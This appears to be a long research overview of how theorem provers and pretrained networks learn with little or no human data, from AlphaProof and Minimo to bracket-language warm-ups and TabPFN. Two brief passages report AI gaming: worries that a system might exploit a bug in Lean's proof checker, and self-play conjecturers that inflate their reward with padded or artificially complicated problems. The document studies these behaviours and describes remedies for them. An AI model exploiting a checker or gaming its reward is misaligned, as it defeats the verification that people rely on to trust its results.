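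*Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (Wang and Deng, 2020) uses Metamath, a formal language whose only rule of inference is substitution. Its generator, MetaGen, picks a known theorem, substitutes new expressions for its variables, and joins the result to proofs it already has. Suppose one proof shows that x² = 1 and x > 0 imply x = 1, and another shows that x³ > 0 implies x > 0. Joining them proves a new theorem, that x² = 1 and x³ > 0 imply x = 1.

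Generating theorems is easier than proving given ones, because the generator doesn't have to reach a particular statement. But if it substitutes freely, it may produce a theorem that assumes 1 = 2. Anything follows from that assumption, so the theorem is worthless, even though it is valid and a checker will accept it. MetaGen avoids this by accepting only assumptions that already appear in an existing proof.

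Another method mutates existing theorems. *Alchemy* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) took theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and replaced part of each statement with something equivalent or with something that implies it. For example, one theorem might say that if a + b > c + d and m > 0, then m(a + b) > m(c + d), and another that a larger exponent gives a larger power of e. Combining them gives a new conclusion, e^{m(a+b)} > e^{m(c+d)}. The new proof undoes the change and then reuses the old proof, and Lean checks the result. This turned 110,657 theorems into 6,326,649. The search for usable combinations took 14 days on 4,096 processor cores for one kind of change and 7 days on 2,048 cores for the other.

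| Test | Without synthetic theorems | With synthetic theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath, prover trained on all 21,786 human proofs | 557 of 2,720 | 600 |
| Metamath, prover trained on 10% of the human proofs | 454 of 2,720 | 472 |
| Metamath, no human proofs | 219 of 2,720 | 357 |
| Lean, Mathlib theorems whose proofs need an unfamiliar lemma | 38.5% | 43.2% |
| Lean, competition problems (the miniF2F test) | 83 of 244 | 89 |

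These gains are real but modest. The six extra competition problems could be partly luck. A simple program that chose lemmas by textual similarity and needed no proofs for training solved 312 problems, which makes the increase from 219 to 357 less impressive.

None of these provers trained without any human data. MetaGen used human theorem statements even in the "no human proofs" row, and the Lean provers were pretrained language models (Llama 3 in the results above). Researchers still use mutation to expand human data. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a way to expand a collection of about 800,000 Lean examples by roughly 2.5 times, using quick sanity checks instead of a full Lean check on each one.

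### Dull theorems and narrow languages

A generator can produce many millions of theorems, few of them worth learning. Only about 50,000 of AlphaGeometry's 100 million synthetic proofs (0.05%) were longer than its average proof on the olympiad test, and the longest had 247 steps. The most useful examples were therefore rare, which is why AlphaGeometry 2's designers rebalanced the mix of examples as well as enlarging the dataset.

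Alchemy had the same problem. It used all the new theorems for additional pretraining, but removing proof steps that used the same lemma left only about 30,000 for each kind of change. Adding more steps of one kind soon stopped helping. In Metamath, Wang and Deng found that removing trivial steps from one part of the prover's training raised its score from 574 to 600.

Wang and Deng's other remedy was to train the generator on human proofs so that it learned which steps to take. Adding 10 million synthetic theorems from a generator that chose steps at random raised the prover's score from 557 to 565, while the trained generator raised it to 600. Most of the gain therefore depended on human proofs, which is a problem for developers who want to avoid human data. AlphaGeometry succeeded without them, perhaps because its constructions already tended to produce interesting figures.

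The formal language also limits the system, which can't learn from theorems it can't express. Even AlphaGeometry 2's language leaves out inequalities, solid geometry and problems with an arbitrary number of points. Extending such a language takes human expertise. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes another geometry system, whose designers added single commands for several elaborate constructions because spelling them out with ruler and compass was too clumsy. Each addition makes the system stronger and builds in more of the designers' knowledge.

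The engine's rules can fall short too. AlphaGeometry 2 failed on two problems, from 2018 and 2023, that people solve with advanced techniques its engine doesn't include. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a pretrained language model working as an agent solved both, and 44 of the 50 problems overall. Sometimes AlphaGeometry's language model is the weak part. AlphaGeometry couldn't solve a 2019 problem, but the engine finished the proof once people supplied three extra points, according to *Newclid* (2024).

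Translating a problem into the language can also change it. The first problem of the 2004 IMO is to prove that a point P lies between B and C, but the version given to AlphaGeometry required proving only that P lies on the line through them. AlphaGeometry proved this and found that one premise was unnecessary, which made its theorem more general than the translated one, but it didn't prove that P lies between B and C.

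The engine may contain mistakes. Duan and colleagues checked AlphaGeometry's published solutions and found that the one for a 2020 problem assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. By their count, AlphaGeometry solved 24 problems, not 25. They suspect a programming error. If they are right, the error may also have affected the training data, because the same engine generated all 100 million examples and nothing else checked them.

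## Learning to prove theorems in a proof assistant

A proof assistant guards against faults like the one Duan and colleagues suspect in AlphaGeometry's engine, because a separate program checks every step of a proof, however a system found it. It also covers far more mathematics than plane geometry. An engine that derives every consequence cannot handle most of that mathematics, so a system has to learn to search for proofs, and it needs theorems to practise on. Whether a prover learned without human data depends mainly on who wrote those theorems and what the network had learned before it saw them.

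### What Lean checks

Most of the recent results use Lean, which dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Here is a theorem in Lean with a two-line proof:

```
theorem chain (a b c : ℕ) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c := by
  apply Nat.le_trans h₁
  exact h₂
```

The first line states the theorem. The letters a, b and c stand for natural numbers, h₁ and h₂ name the two assumptions, and a ≤ c is the claim to prove, which Lean calls the goal. The second line uses a library theorem that x ≤ y and y ≤ z together imply x ≤ z. Since h₁ provides the first inequality, Lean changes the goal to the second, b ≤ c. The last line cites h₂, which is exactly that statement. No goals remain, so Lean accepts the proof. If the last line had cited h₁, Lean would have reported an error.

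Each proof step is called a tactic. Some tactics do much more than these two. One called "omega" solves many problems about whole numbers and would prove this theorem in a single step. A tactic called "sorry" closes any goal without proving it, so people can leave gaps while they work, but a finished proof must not contain it.

Whatever tactics a proof uses, a small program called the kernel decides whether to accept it. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that users should also export important proofs and run them through independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a system might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner hasn't seen an AI system try this without being told to.

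For a learning system, proving a theorem in Lean is something like playing a board game. The remaining goals are the position, tactics are the moves, and the system wins when no goals are left. But the number of possible moves is unlimited, because a tactic can cite any library theorem and contain any expression.

### How AlphaProof learned

DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. The system applies AlphaZero's loop to Lean. Its 3-billion-weight network takes the current goals as input and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs. The search tries the suggestions in Lean and concentrates on the promising ones.

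AlphaProof changes AlphaZero's search to handle tactics that split a goal into several. For example, a tactic can split the goal of proving that x lies between 0 and 1 into two, one for each bound. Every part has to be proved, unlike in Go, where a player needs only one good move, so AlphaProof judges a split goal by its hardest part. If one half seems to need two more tactics and the other nine, the search counts the position as nine steps from the end and puts most of its effort into the second half.

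A network with random weights would almost never write a valid tactic, so DeepMind first pretrained AlphaProof on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then fine-tuned the network on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, needed problems to train on. DeepMind collected about a million in ordinary language and fine-tuned Gemini, its general language model, to translate them into Lean (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). This produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem, according to Nature Asia. Many translations must have been wrong, but this matters less in training than one might expect, because Lean checks the proof against the statement as written, and a proof of a mistranslated problem is still correct. False statements are useful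 too, because AlphaProof spent half of its attempts trying to disprove the statement it was given.

The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* shows how the designers kept the problems at the right difficulty. In choosing what to attempt next, they gave statements they classed as "interesting" a weight of 1, undecided ones 0.1, thoroughly proved ones 0.001 and disproved ones 0. The first search on a statement ran 250 simulations, and each failure made the next search 17% longer, up to a limit of 16,000 simulations, reached after about 27 failures.

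If search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can train further for that problem alone. A language model writes a very large number of variants, such as special cases or versions with fewer variables, and AlphaProof tries to prove them alongside the original. Any variant it proves becomes training data, which may help it prove the original. DeepMind calls this test-time reinforcement learning.

The supplement gives the share of past olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved with increasing amounts of computation:

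| Method | Computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Search and training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Search and training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The third row uses 100 times as much computation as the second, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, and a longer search might have found some of the extra proofs. But in algebra, searching for 360 times as long added only 8 points, while a further hundredfold increase in computation, with training on variants, added 15. This suggests that the training helped more than spending the same computation on search would have.

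### The olympiad result and what came from people

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. One was the hardest in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. The two it missed were both in combinatorics, its weakest subject in the table. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem.

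One of AlphaProof's published proofs shows how much the tactics contribute. The second problem of the 2020 olympiad gives four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof's proof has two steps. The first cites a library theorem, the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, to show that the product of powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls a tactic that searches for proofs of inequalities by multiplying known facts together, and gives it four cubes, such as (a − b)³, as hints. Choosing the theorem and the hints takes skill, but the human-written tactic does the long algebra, much as the symbolic engine does in AlphaGeometry.

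People supplied the following to AlphaProof:

- the 300 billion tokens of pretraining text
- the 300,000 Mathlib proof steps, which also made up 10% of the training examples throughout the main reinforcement learning stage
- about a million problems in ordinary language, and the human text behind the Gemini model that translated them
- Lean's tactics and the library theorems that AlphaProof can cite
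- at the olympiad, Lean translations of the problems, which people wrote by hand

For problems that ask for an answer, such as "determine all numbers for which...", a separate system that worked in ordinary language also helped find the answer before AlphaProof proved it correct.

AlphaProof generated the proofs itself. During training it stored up to 60 million proof steps, 200 times as many as it had from Mathlib. No person wrote these steps, but the network that produced them had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics.

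### Provers that start nearer to nothing

*Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019) describes DeepHOL Zero, a system that Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues at Google built to prove theorems in HOL Light, an older proof assistant. It learned without any human proofs, though the theorem statements came from HOL Light's human-written library.

The main difficulty for DeepHOL Zero was choosing which earlier theorems to use in a proof. The library holds thousands, and an untrained network picks among them almost at random, so it finds too few proofs to learn from. Bansal and colleagues had the program also try theorems that shared symbols with the goal, giving more weight to rare symbols. If the goal mentions a cosine, for example, the program tends to try theorems about cosines. This found enough proofs for the network to start learning. DeepHOL Zero outperformed provers trained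 only on human proofs and came close to one that combined human proofs with reinforcement learning.

So human proofs were largely replaceable, at least in this library. Human theorem statements may be harder to replace, because besides supplying practice, they were chosen and ordered by mathematicians so that each theorem helps to prove later ones. A prover that can cite everything earlier in the library may need only a short proof for a theorem that it would have no realistic chance of proving from the axioms alone.

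Minimo, described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024), uses no human-written theorem statements either. It starts with a small, randomly initialised language model and the axioms of one area of mathematics, and the same model learns both to pose conjectures and to prove them.

A random model would normally produce meaningless strings. Minimo prevents this by computing at each point which symbols could still lead to a well-formed statement, and restricting the model to those. After "n +", for example, the model must continue with a number. Every conjecture is therefore meaningful, though it may be false or trivial.

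After each round of proof attempts, Minimo measures how hard each proved conjecture was by the probability that its network gave to the successful proof. If the network gave the steps of a three-step proof probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the whole proof had a probability of 0.01, so the conjecture was hard. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the whole proof had a probability of about 0.65, so the conjecture was easy. Minimo then trains the network on the conjectures with these difficulty labels and prompts it for hard ones. As the network gets better at proving, conjectures that were hard become easy, so the standard for a hard conjecture rises.

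Minimo also learns from failed searches. A search that doesn't reach its goal usually proves other statements along the way, and Minimo trains on those as if they had been the goals. This matters most early on, when nearly every search fails.

Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. In all three it learned to pose harder conjectures and to prove more of them. It also got better at proving human-written theorems it had never trained on, which were introductory exercises from a logic textbook and from the Natural Number Game, a tutorial that builds up arithmetic from its axioms. Minimo is by far the closest of these systems to AlphaZero in spirit, but it made the least progress.

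### Rewarding a model for posing problems

The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), from Dong and Ma's *STP: Self-play LLM Theorem Provers with Iterative Conjecturing and Proving* (2025), uses one pretrained language model both to write conjectures and to prove them. The model reads a known theorem, writes a related statement, and tries several times to prove it. Lean checks each attempt.

The conjecturer trains on statements that the prover could barely prove, meaning that at least one attempt succeeded but no more than about a quarter did. A statement with no successful attempt may be false, and the prover learns nothing from one it always proves. The statements in between are certainly true but still difficult. The reward is simple to calculate and needs no human judgement.

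It can also be exploited. Suppose the prover can prove each of 20 unrelated easy facts 90% of the time. A conjecture that joins them all with "and" has a success rate of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, which is within the rewarded range even though proving it teaches the prover nothing. A conjecturer that finds such a trick can also repeat it until the problems are nearly identical. To keep the problems varied, Dong and Ma gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the unproved statements in their training set.

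STP proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of contest-style problems in Lean. The previous best method, which trained repeatedly on its own successful proofs but posed no new problems, had proved 13.2%.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of training for much longer and found that progress levels off. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the conjecturer, which learns to earn its reward by posing artificially complicated problems. To fix this, they add a third role, the guide, which the same language model plays. The guide scores each conjecture on whether it is stated cleanly and whether solving it would help with a particular unsolved problem.

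With the guide, the method took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the estimated ceiling of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method tested. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights had solved more problems than one with 671 billion weights given four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model because it had spent 200 rounds working towards those problems, but the gain from training is still large.

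The guide works only because the language model has already learned something from human writing about what a sensible mathematical statement looks like. Minimo has no such guide and counts a conjecture as good if it is hard for its own prover, a measure that Bailey and colleagues found a conjecturer learns to exploit. Posing problems may therefore be the task where human mathematics is hardest to do without.

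### The research results of 2026

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (May 2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at DeepMind tested AlphaProof Nexus, a system for open research problems, on 353 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators that people had stated in Lean. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a few hundred dollars of computation each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years.

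Despite the name, AlphaProof is an optional part of this system. The main work falls to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, which writes a draft proof with gaps, reads Lean's error messages and revises. The full version also ranks earlier drafts to decide which to build on, and can send a gap to AlphaProof. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared versions on the nine Erdős problems:

- Gemini with Lean's error messages, and nothing else, solved all nine.
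- The full version cost two to five times less on two of the harder problems, and about twice as much on most of the others.
- AlphaProof's search by itself solved none.
- Smaller Gemini models with the same error messages solved none.

The researchers see this as part of a shift from specially trained systems to simple loops around stronger language models. It is discouraging for anyone hoping to train a prover without human text, because a general model with a checker and no special training for these problems did what AlphaProof couldn't do after training on 80 million practice problems.

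The experiments also show that Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. Two of the Erdős problems originally referred to the "density" of a set of numbers, and the system found proofs under one definition of density. This exposed an ambiguity, the wording was corrected to use a different definition, and the system solved the corrected versions too. For a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list, the system proved a version about real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Approximate numerical calculations produced a candidate counterexample to the complex-valued version. The researchers stated the counterexample in Lean, and the system proved that it worked.

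Larger results followed in the autumn. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that meet every condition in a list, such as "x or y or not z". Trying all the possibilities takes 2ⁿ steps, and under the hypothesis, any method needs time that grows exponentially with n. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the hypothesis is false. Popular AI reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) that the result came from an internal AI system. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The paper credits the discovery to "an internal research Claude model". Both companies wrote their results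 in Lean.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. One of these checkers, Breitner's, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

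All of these systems almost certainly began with human text. Anthropic's published recipes for Claude models start from it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given fewer details about the internal models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it is safe to infer from how both companies build their models that these began with human text too.

Claude also relied on people while writing the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s reporting that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude with expert advice, and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, so Claude had to supply formal proofs of whatever Mathlib lacked. In September, Claude had similarly formalised the existing human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean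 in 11 days, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### How much has been reached without human mathematics

A system that started from random weights and axioms alone has learned to prove introductory exercises in logic, arithmetic and group theory. DeepHOL Zero, given a human library of theorem statements but no proofs, could prove a good part of a library that extends into university mathematics. AlphaGeometry reached olympiad level from random weights, but only in plane geometry and with an engine containing many human-designed rules. No system trained from scratch has solved a notable open research problem.

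That record is weaker evidence against the approach than it looks. Minimo was a small academic experiment, while AlphaProof could use 500 TPU-days on a single problem. No published prover that starts from axioms has had nearly that much computation, so Sutton's argument that general methods win once computing gets cheap enough hasn't had a fair test here.

Mathematics may still be harder than Go for a system that learns alone. A Go program that plays pointless moves soon loses to its opponent, but a program that poses its own theorems could go on proving useless ones indefinitely, since infinitely many statements are true, difficult and useless, and Lean accepts a proof of any of them. Human mathematicians avoid this partly by inventing definitions, such as "prime number" or "group", that make later theorems short and worth having. A useful experiment would give a Minimo-like system far more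 computation and then count how many theorems from a human library it could prove without having trained on them.

DeepHOL Zero's compromise may be the most practical one for safety. Formal statements contain a lot of information about mathematics and very little about people, especially if the developer strips out comments and theorem names. A prover trained on them would learn mathematicians' judgement about what is worth proving without training on any English text. It would also be much weaker than Claude or Gemini, and the 2026 results show how large that gap has become.

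## Pretraining on the output of programs and formal languages

A prover trained on a formal library, such as DeepHOL Zero, still gets its subject matter from mathematicians. Researchers have also trained networks on data with no subject matter, such as random strings of brackets or the output of randomly generated programs. Some of these networks then predict English text, images and music better than chance, and others learn from real data faster than a network that starts from random weights.

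This is puzzling because, by a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation on a signal can increase the information it contains about its source. A model shouldn't be able to learn anything about English from balanced brackets printed by a few lines of code.

### Why generated data can teach anything

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, argues that data is valuable to a learner for its structure, not for how much information it contains. A string of random characters contains as much information as possible, but a network can learn nothing from it because no part of it helps to predict the rest. Passing that string through a program may reduce the information, but it adds patterns, some of which also occur in real data. For example, a character that is common at the start of a string is usually common at the end too.

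Bloem borrows an illustration from a textbook. A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random has to get every character of Shakespeare right, but a monkey at a computer only has to type a program that prints Shakespeare. The program is shorter than the text because it can exploit regularities in English, so the second monkey will succeed much sooner.

The *universal distribution* makes this idea precise. It is the distribution of what a computer prints when its program is made of random bits. A particular n-bit program occurs with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the outputs of short programs are common. If a 50-bit program prints 1,000 alternating zeros and ones, that string has a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if each digit came from a coin toss.

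A predictor based on this distribution does nearly as well as one given the data's true source. If a 200-bit program can simulate the source, the first predictor's total loss is at most about 200 bits higher, however long the data is. Over a million characters, that is 0.0002 bits per character. Bloem argues that this doesn't contradict the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no predictor beats any other when averaged over all possible data, because real data comes from processes that a computer with a source of randomness could simulate.

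Nobody can sample from the universal distribution exactly, because some programs never stop. Bloem approximates it by passing noise through small neural networks with random weights, then passing the results through new random networks. He trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on about 20 million of these sequences. Without further training, the transformers predicted Wikipedia text, a German book and computer code much better than chance, and larger ones did better. They also beat a simple statistical predictor that counts which characters tend to follow which, but the simple predictor did better on most of the artificial test data. The transformers couldn't master sequences of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. Bloem concedes that "universal" slightly overstates what he built.

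### A short warm-up before real data

The use of such data that takes the least compute is to train a network on it briefly before training on ordinary text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compared four artificial languages for this first stage, using a 160-million-parameter model that then trained on about 665 million tokens of web text.

| Language | Example | Effect on learning web text |
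|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, one type | ((())) | Helped |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | ([{}]) | Helped more |
| Brackets of 64 types that may cross | ([{])} | Helped most |
| A string followed by its copy | 123123 | Hurt |

Hu and colleagues think a useful language should have nested dependencies, as English does when a clause sits inside another clause. They also think a transformer should be able to learn it well enough to handle strings longer than those in training. Crossing brackets meet the second condition because the network only has to count how many brackets of each type are still open. Nested brackets of many types also require it to track the order in which they opened.

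Several controls suggest that the bracket rule itself matters. Warming up on random strings made later learning worse. Strings that matched the real ones in the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples, but didn't follow the rule, did worse than the real ones. The warm-up also had a lasting effect on the network. After training the network on web text, Hu and colleagues kept only the half of its attention heads (the parts that relate one word to another) that mattered most for brackets. This half predicted text better than halves chosen at random.

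The paper measures the saving by calculating how much ordinary training each warm-up step replaces. In the worked example, 500 warm-up steps followed by 6,000 steps on text reach the same error as 10,000 steps on text alone. Each warm-up step replaces (10,000 − 6,000) / 500 = 8 steps on text, and the total saving is 1 − 6,500/10,000 = 35%. In the largest experiment, with a model of a billion weights, 1.10 billion tokens including the warm-up matched 1.63 billion tokens of text alone. That is a saving of 33%, and each warm-up token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

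Warm-up becomes less useful if it runs too long. Crossing brackets helped most at 500 steps, the shortest warm-up tested, and nested brackets at about 1,000. Beyond those points, further bracket training made the model worse at learning text. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in chemistry. For four of its five artificial tasks, the benefit peaked at moderate training and then shrank as the network nearly mastered the task. With the longest warm-ups, the network often did worse than one that started from random weights.

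Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, used even shorter warm-ups and other simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates, or merging two lists without repeats. About 2 million tokens of this procedural data, or 0.1–0.3% of the amount of ordinary data, gave clearly better results on web text, code and mathematics. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much ordinary data a model could do without:

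| Ordinary data | Usual amount (tokens) | Warm-up (tokens) | Share of the usual data needed for equal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code with comments | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics problems | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |

The study's most informative control used small networks and simple tests, such as finding one value in a list of 30 labelled items. A warm-up on balanced brackets raised accuracy on that test from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling the symbols within each warm-up sequence, which destroyed only their order, removed the advantage. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also sharply reduced accuracy, so the warm-up does more than set the weights to a convenient size.

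Training on bracket strings can also improve vision models. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) devoted 1% of an image classifier's training budget to bracket strings, and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. They estimate that the bracket training was equivalent to 28% of the photographs. Each new model may not need its own bracket training. In *Procedural Core* (Shinnick, Internò and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained a network with about a million distinct weights on brackets, then copied and tiled those weights to fill a vision model with 85 million. This improved accuracy by 2.2 points over random starting weights.

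The savings may shrink at the scale of commercial models. Jiang and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on up to about 10 billion tokens, while Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens. Friedemann and colleagues found that the benefit was largest when real data was scarce, and in Bloem's experiments a warmed-up model reached its final level sooner but ended up about as good as one without a warm-up. A warm-up also doesn't serve the safety motive, because the model goes on to train on human text.

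### Pretraining with no natural data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used no ordinary data. They started two transformers, a generator and a learner, from random weights. The generator writes programs, and the learner practises predicting their output one byte at a time. Computers store text, pictures and sound as bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), so the same learner can be tested on all of them.

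The programs run on a simple universal machine, one that could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Its language has eight instructions. In the program `+[.++]`, each plus sign adds 1 to a memory cell, the brackets repeat whatever is inside them until the cell is zero, and the full stop prints the cell's value, so the program prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Any string of instructions will run, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops after a fixed number of steps. An untrained generator can therefore start producing data at once, unlike AlphaProof's network, which needed pretraining first.

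Each round of training has three steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The researchers' code adds slightly altered copies of earlier successful programs and some old programs, which keeps the generator from forgetting them.
2. The machine runs all the programs. Some read random bytes as input, so they print something different each time.
3. The learner trains once on the output, and the generator trains to write programs that earn more reward.

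Choosing the reward is the difficult part. Cowsik and colleagues wanted to reward output that the learner could still learn from. They first considered rewarding output that was hard for the learner to predict, much as the theorem prover STP rewards hard conjectures. But the generator could make any output hard to predict by mixing in random bytes, which would teach the learner nothing.

Their solution uses the learner's own history. A pattern that occurs in many programs keeps pushing the learner's weights in the same direction, while the pushes from random noise tend to cancel out. The reward for a program therefore measures how closely the changes its output calls for line up with the way the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far:

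r = | Σ P_j · g_j · d_j |

The sum is over the learner's weights. For weight j, g_j is the rate at which the learner's error on this output changes as the weight increases, d_j is the weight's value at the halfway point minus its value now, and P_j is a scaling factor from the training method.

Suppose the learner has two weights and both scaling factors are 1. Since the halfway point, the first weight has risen by 0.3 and the second hasn't moved, so d is (−0.3, 0). One program's output has g = (−2, 0.1), so raising the first weight further would reduce the error, and the program's reward is 0.6. A program that prints noise might have g = (0.1, −2) and a reward of only 0.03. If the learner already predicts a program's output perfectly, g is zero and so is the reward.

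Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after trying several in small experiments. The table gives the error, in bits per byte, of a learner with a million weights. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 8.

| How the generator learns | Web text | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The reward above | 5.34 | 5.96 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 7.14 |
| Reward for how much the learner's error on the output fell | 7.40 | 7.59 |
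| No generator, only random programs | 7.75 | 7.83 |
| The reward above with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 |

Rewarding the fall in error did little better than random programs, partly because some of its training runs went badly wrong. Shuffling the rewards preserved about three quarters of the gain over random programs on web text, but only about a third on photographs. Much of the gain on web text must therefore come from other parts of the loop, such as altering and replaying earlier programs.

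### How well it works

A score of 5.34 bits on web text is about as uncertain as choosing among 40 equally likely bytes. So this learner is well ahead of chance, but it doesn't know English. The more important result is how the error falls as the researchers spend more computation, C. They fit the curve

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where E is a floor that more computation can't reduce and α is the rate of improvement. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about 25% of the error above the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. The rates for images, speech and code were also similar to the published ones or somewhat higher. This doesn't make the models as good as those trained on real data, because their floor is higher.

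The choice of programs matters, since the error fell much more slowly with purely random ones. In 164 million random programs, the researchers found none that printed a geometric, quadratic, cubic or Fibonacci sequence (in which each number is the sum of the previous two). The generator had produced programs for all four by round 512, after writing roughly half a million programs.

The researchers also compared the method with training on random grammars, small sets of rules for building strings out of nested parts. Grammars did better on text and code, which have this nested structure. The generator's programs did substantially better on images, music, speech and other audio. A developer who knows the target domain can therefore do better with a generator designed for it, but this builds in more human knowledge.

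The learner can also pick up a new task from examples without changing its weights. When shown pairs of numbers followed by their sums, it first copied earlier numbers, then its predictions became very uncertain, and after about eight examples it began to add correctly. It also learned to reverse strings and look up values in a list. Learners trained on random programs or random grammars couldn't do all of these tasks.

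All of these models have fewer than 25 million weights, so Hu and colleagues' largest model is at least 40 times bigger. The main open question is whether the trend continues at larger sizes. The experiments also used some natural data. The researchers chose four settings, such as the learning rate, by testing models on a mixture of web text and human DNA, because nothing in the training itself shows which settings will work best on real data. This probably inflates the results on those two kinds of data, but four numbers per model size can contain little information about people. The researchers also introduced some human knowledge by adding ten shortcut instructions for patterns that human programmers use often.

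### Tables and pictures

Training only on synthetic data is already practical for tables, such as a bank's list of customers with their incomes, debts and whether they repaid a loan. TabPFN, a transformer from Prior Labs, takes the whole table and a new row as input and predicts the row's missing entry in one pass, without updating its weights.

*TabClustPFN* (2026) explains how TabPFN learned to do this. A program generated about 130 million artificial tables from random *structural causal models*, sets of equations that determine how some columns depend on others. The network was given some complete rows from each table and had to predict the hidden entries in the rest. It learned to approximate a probability calculation that weighs every possible set of equations by how well it fits the data.

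Suppose only two sets are possible, equally likely at first, and the bank's existing rows are nine times as probable under the first as under the second. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.1. If the first set gives the new customer an 80% chance of repaying and the second gives 20%, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

*TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Sidhoum et al., 2026) describes the current version, which still trains only on synthetic tables and accepts up to a million rows. Prior Labs reports that a single pass of the model beats every other model on TabArena, a standard test, including models tuned and combined for each table. Google followed in June 2026 with a similar model, described in *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026). It trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic tables, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*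 (2026). Human knowledge enters these systems through the generator, whose designers choose equations that make the synthetic tables resemble real ones.

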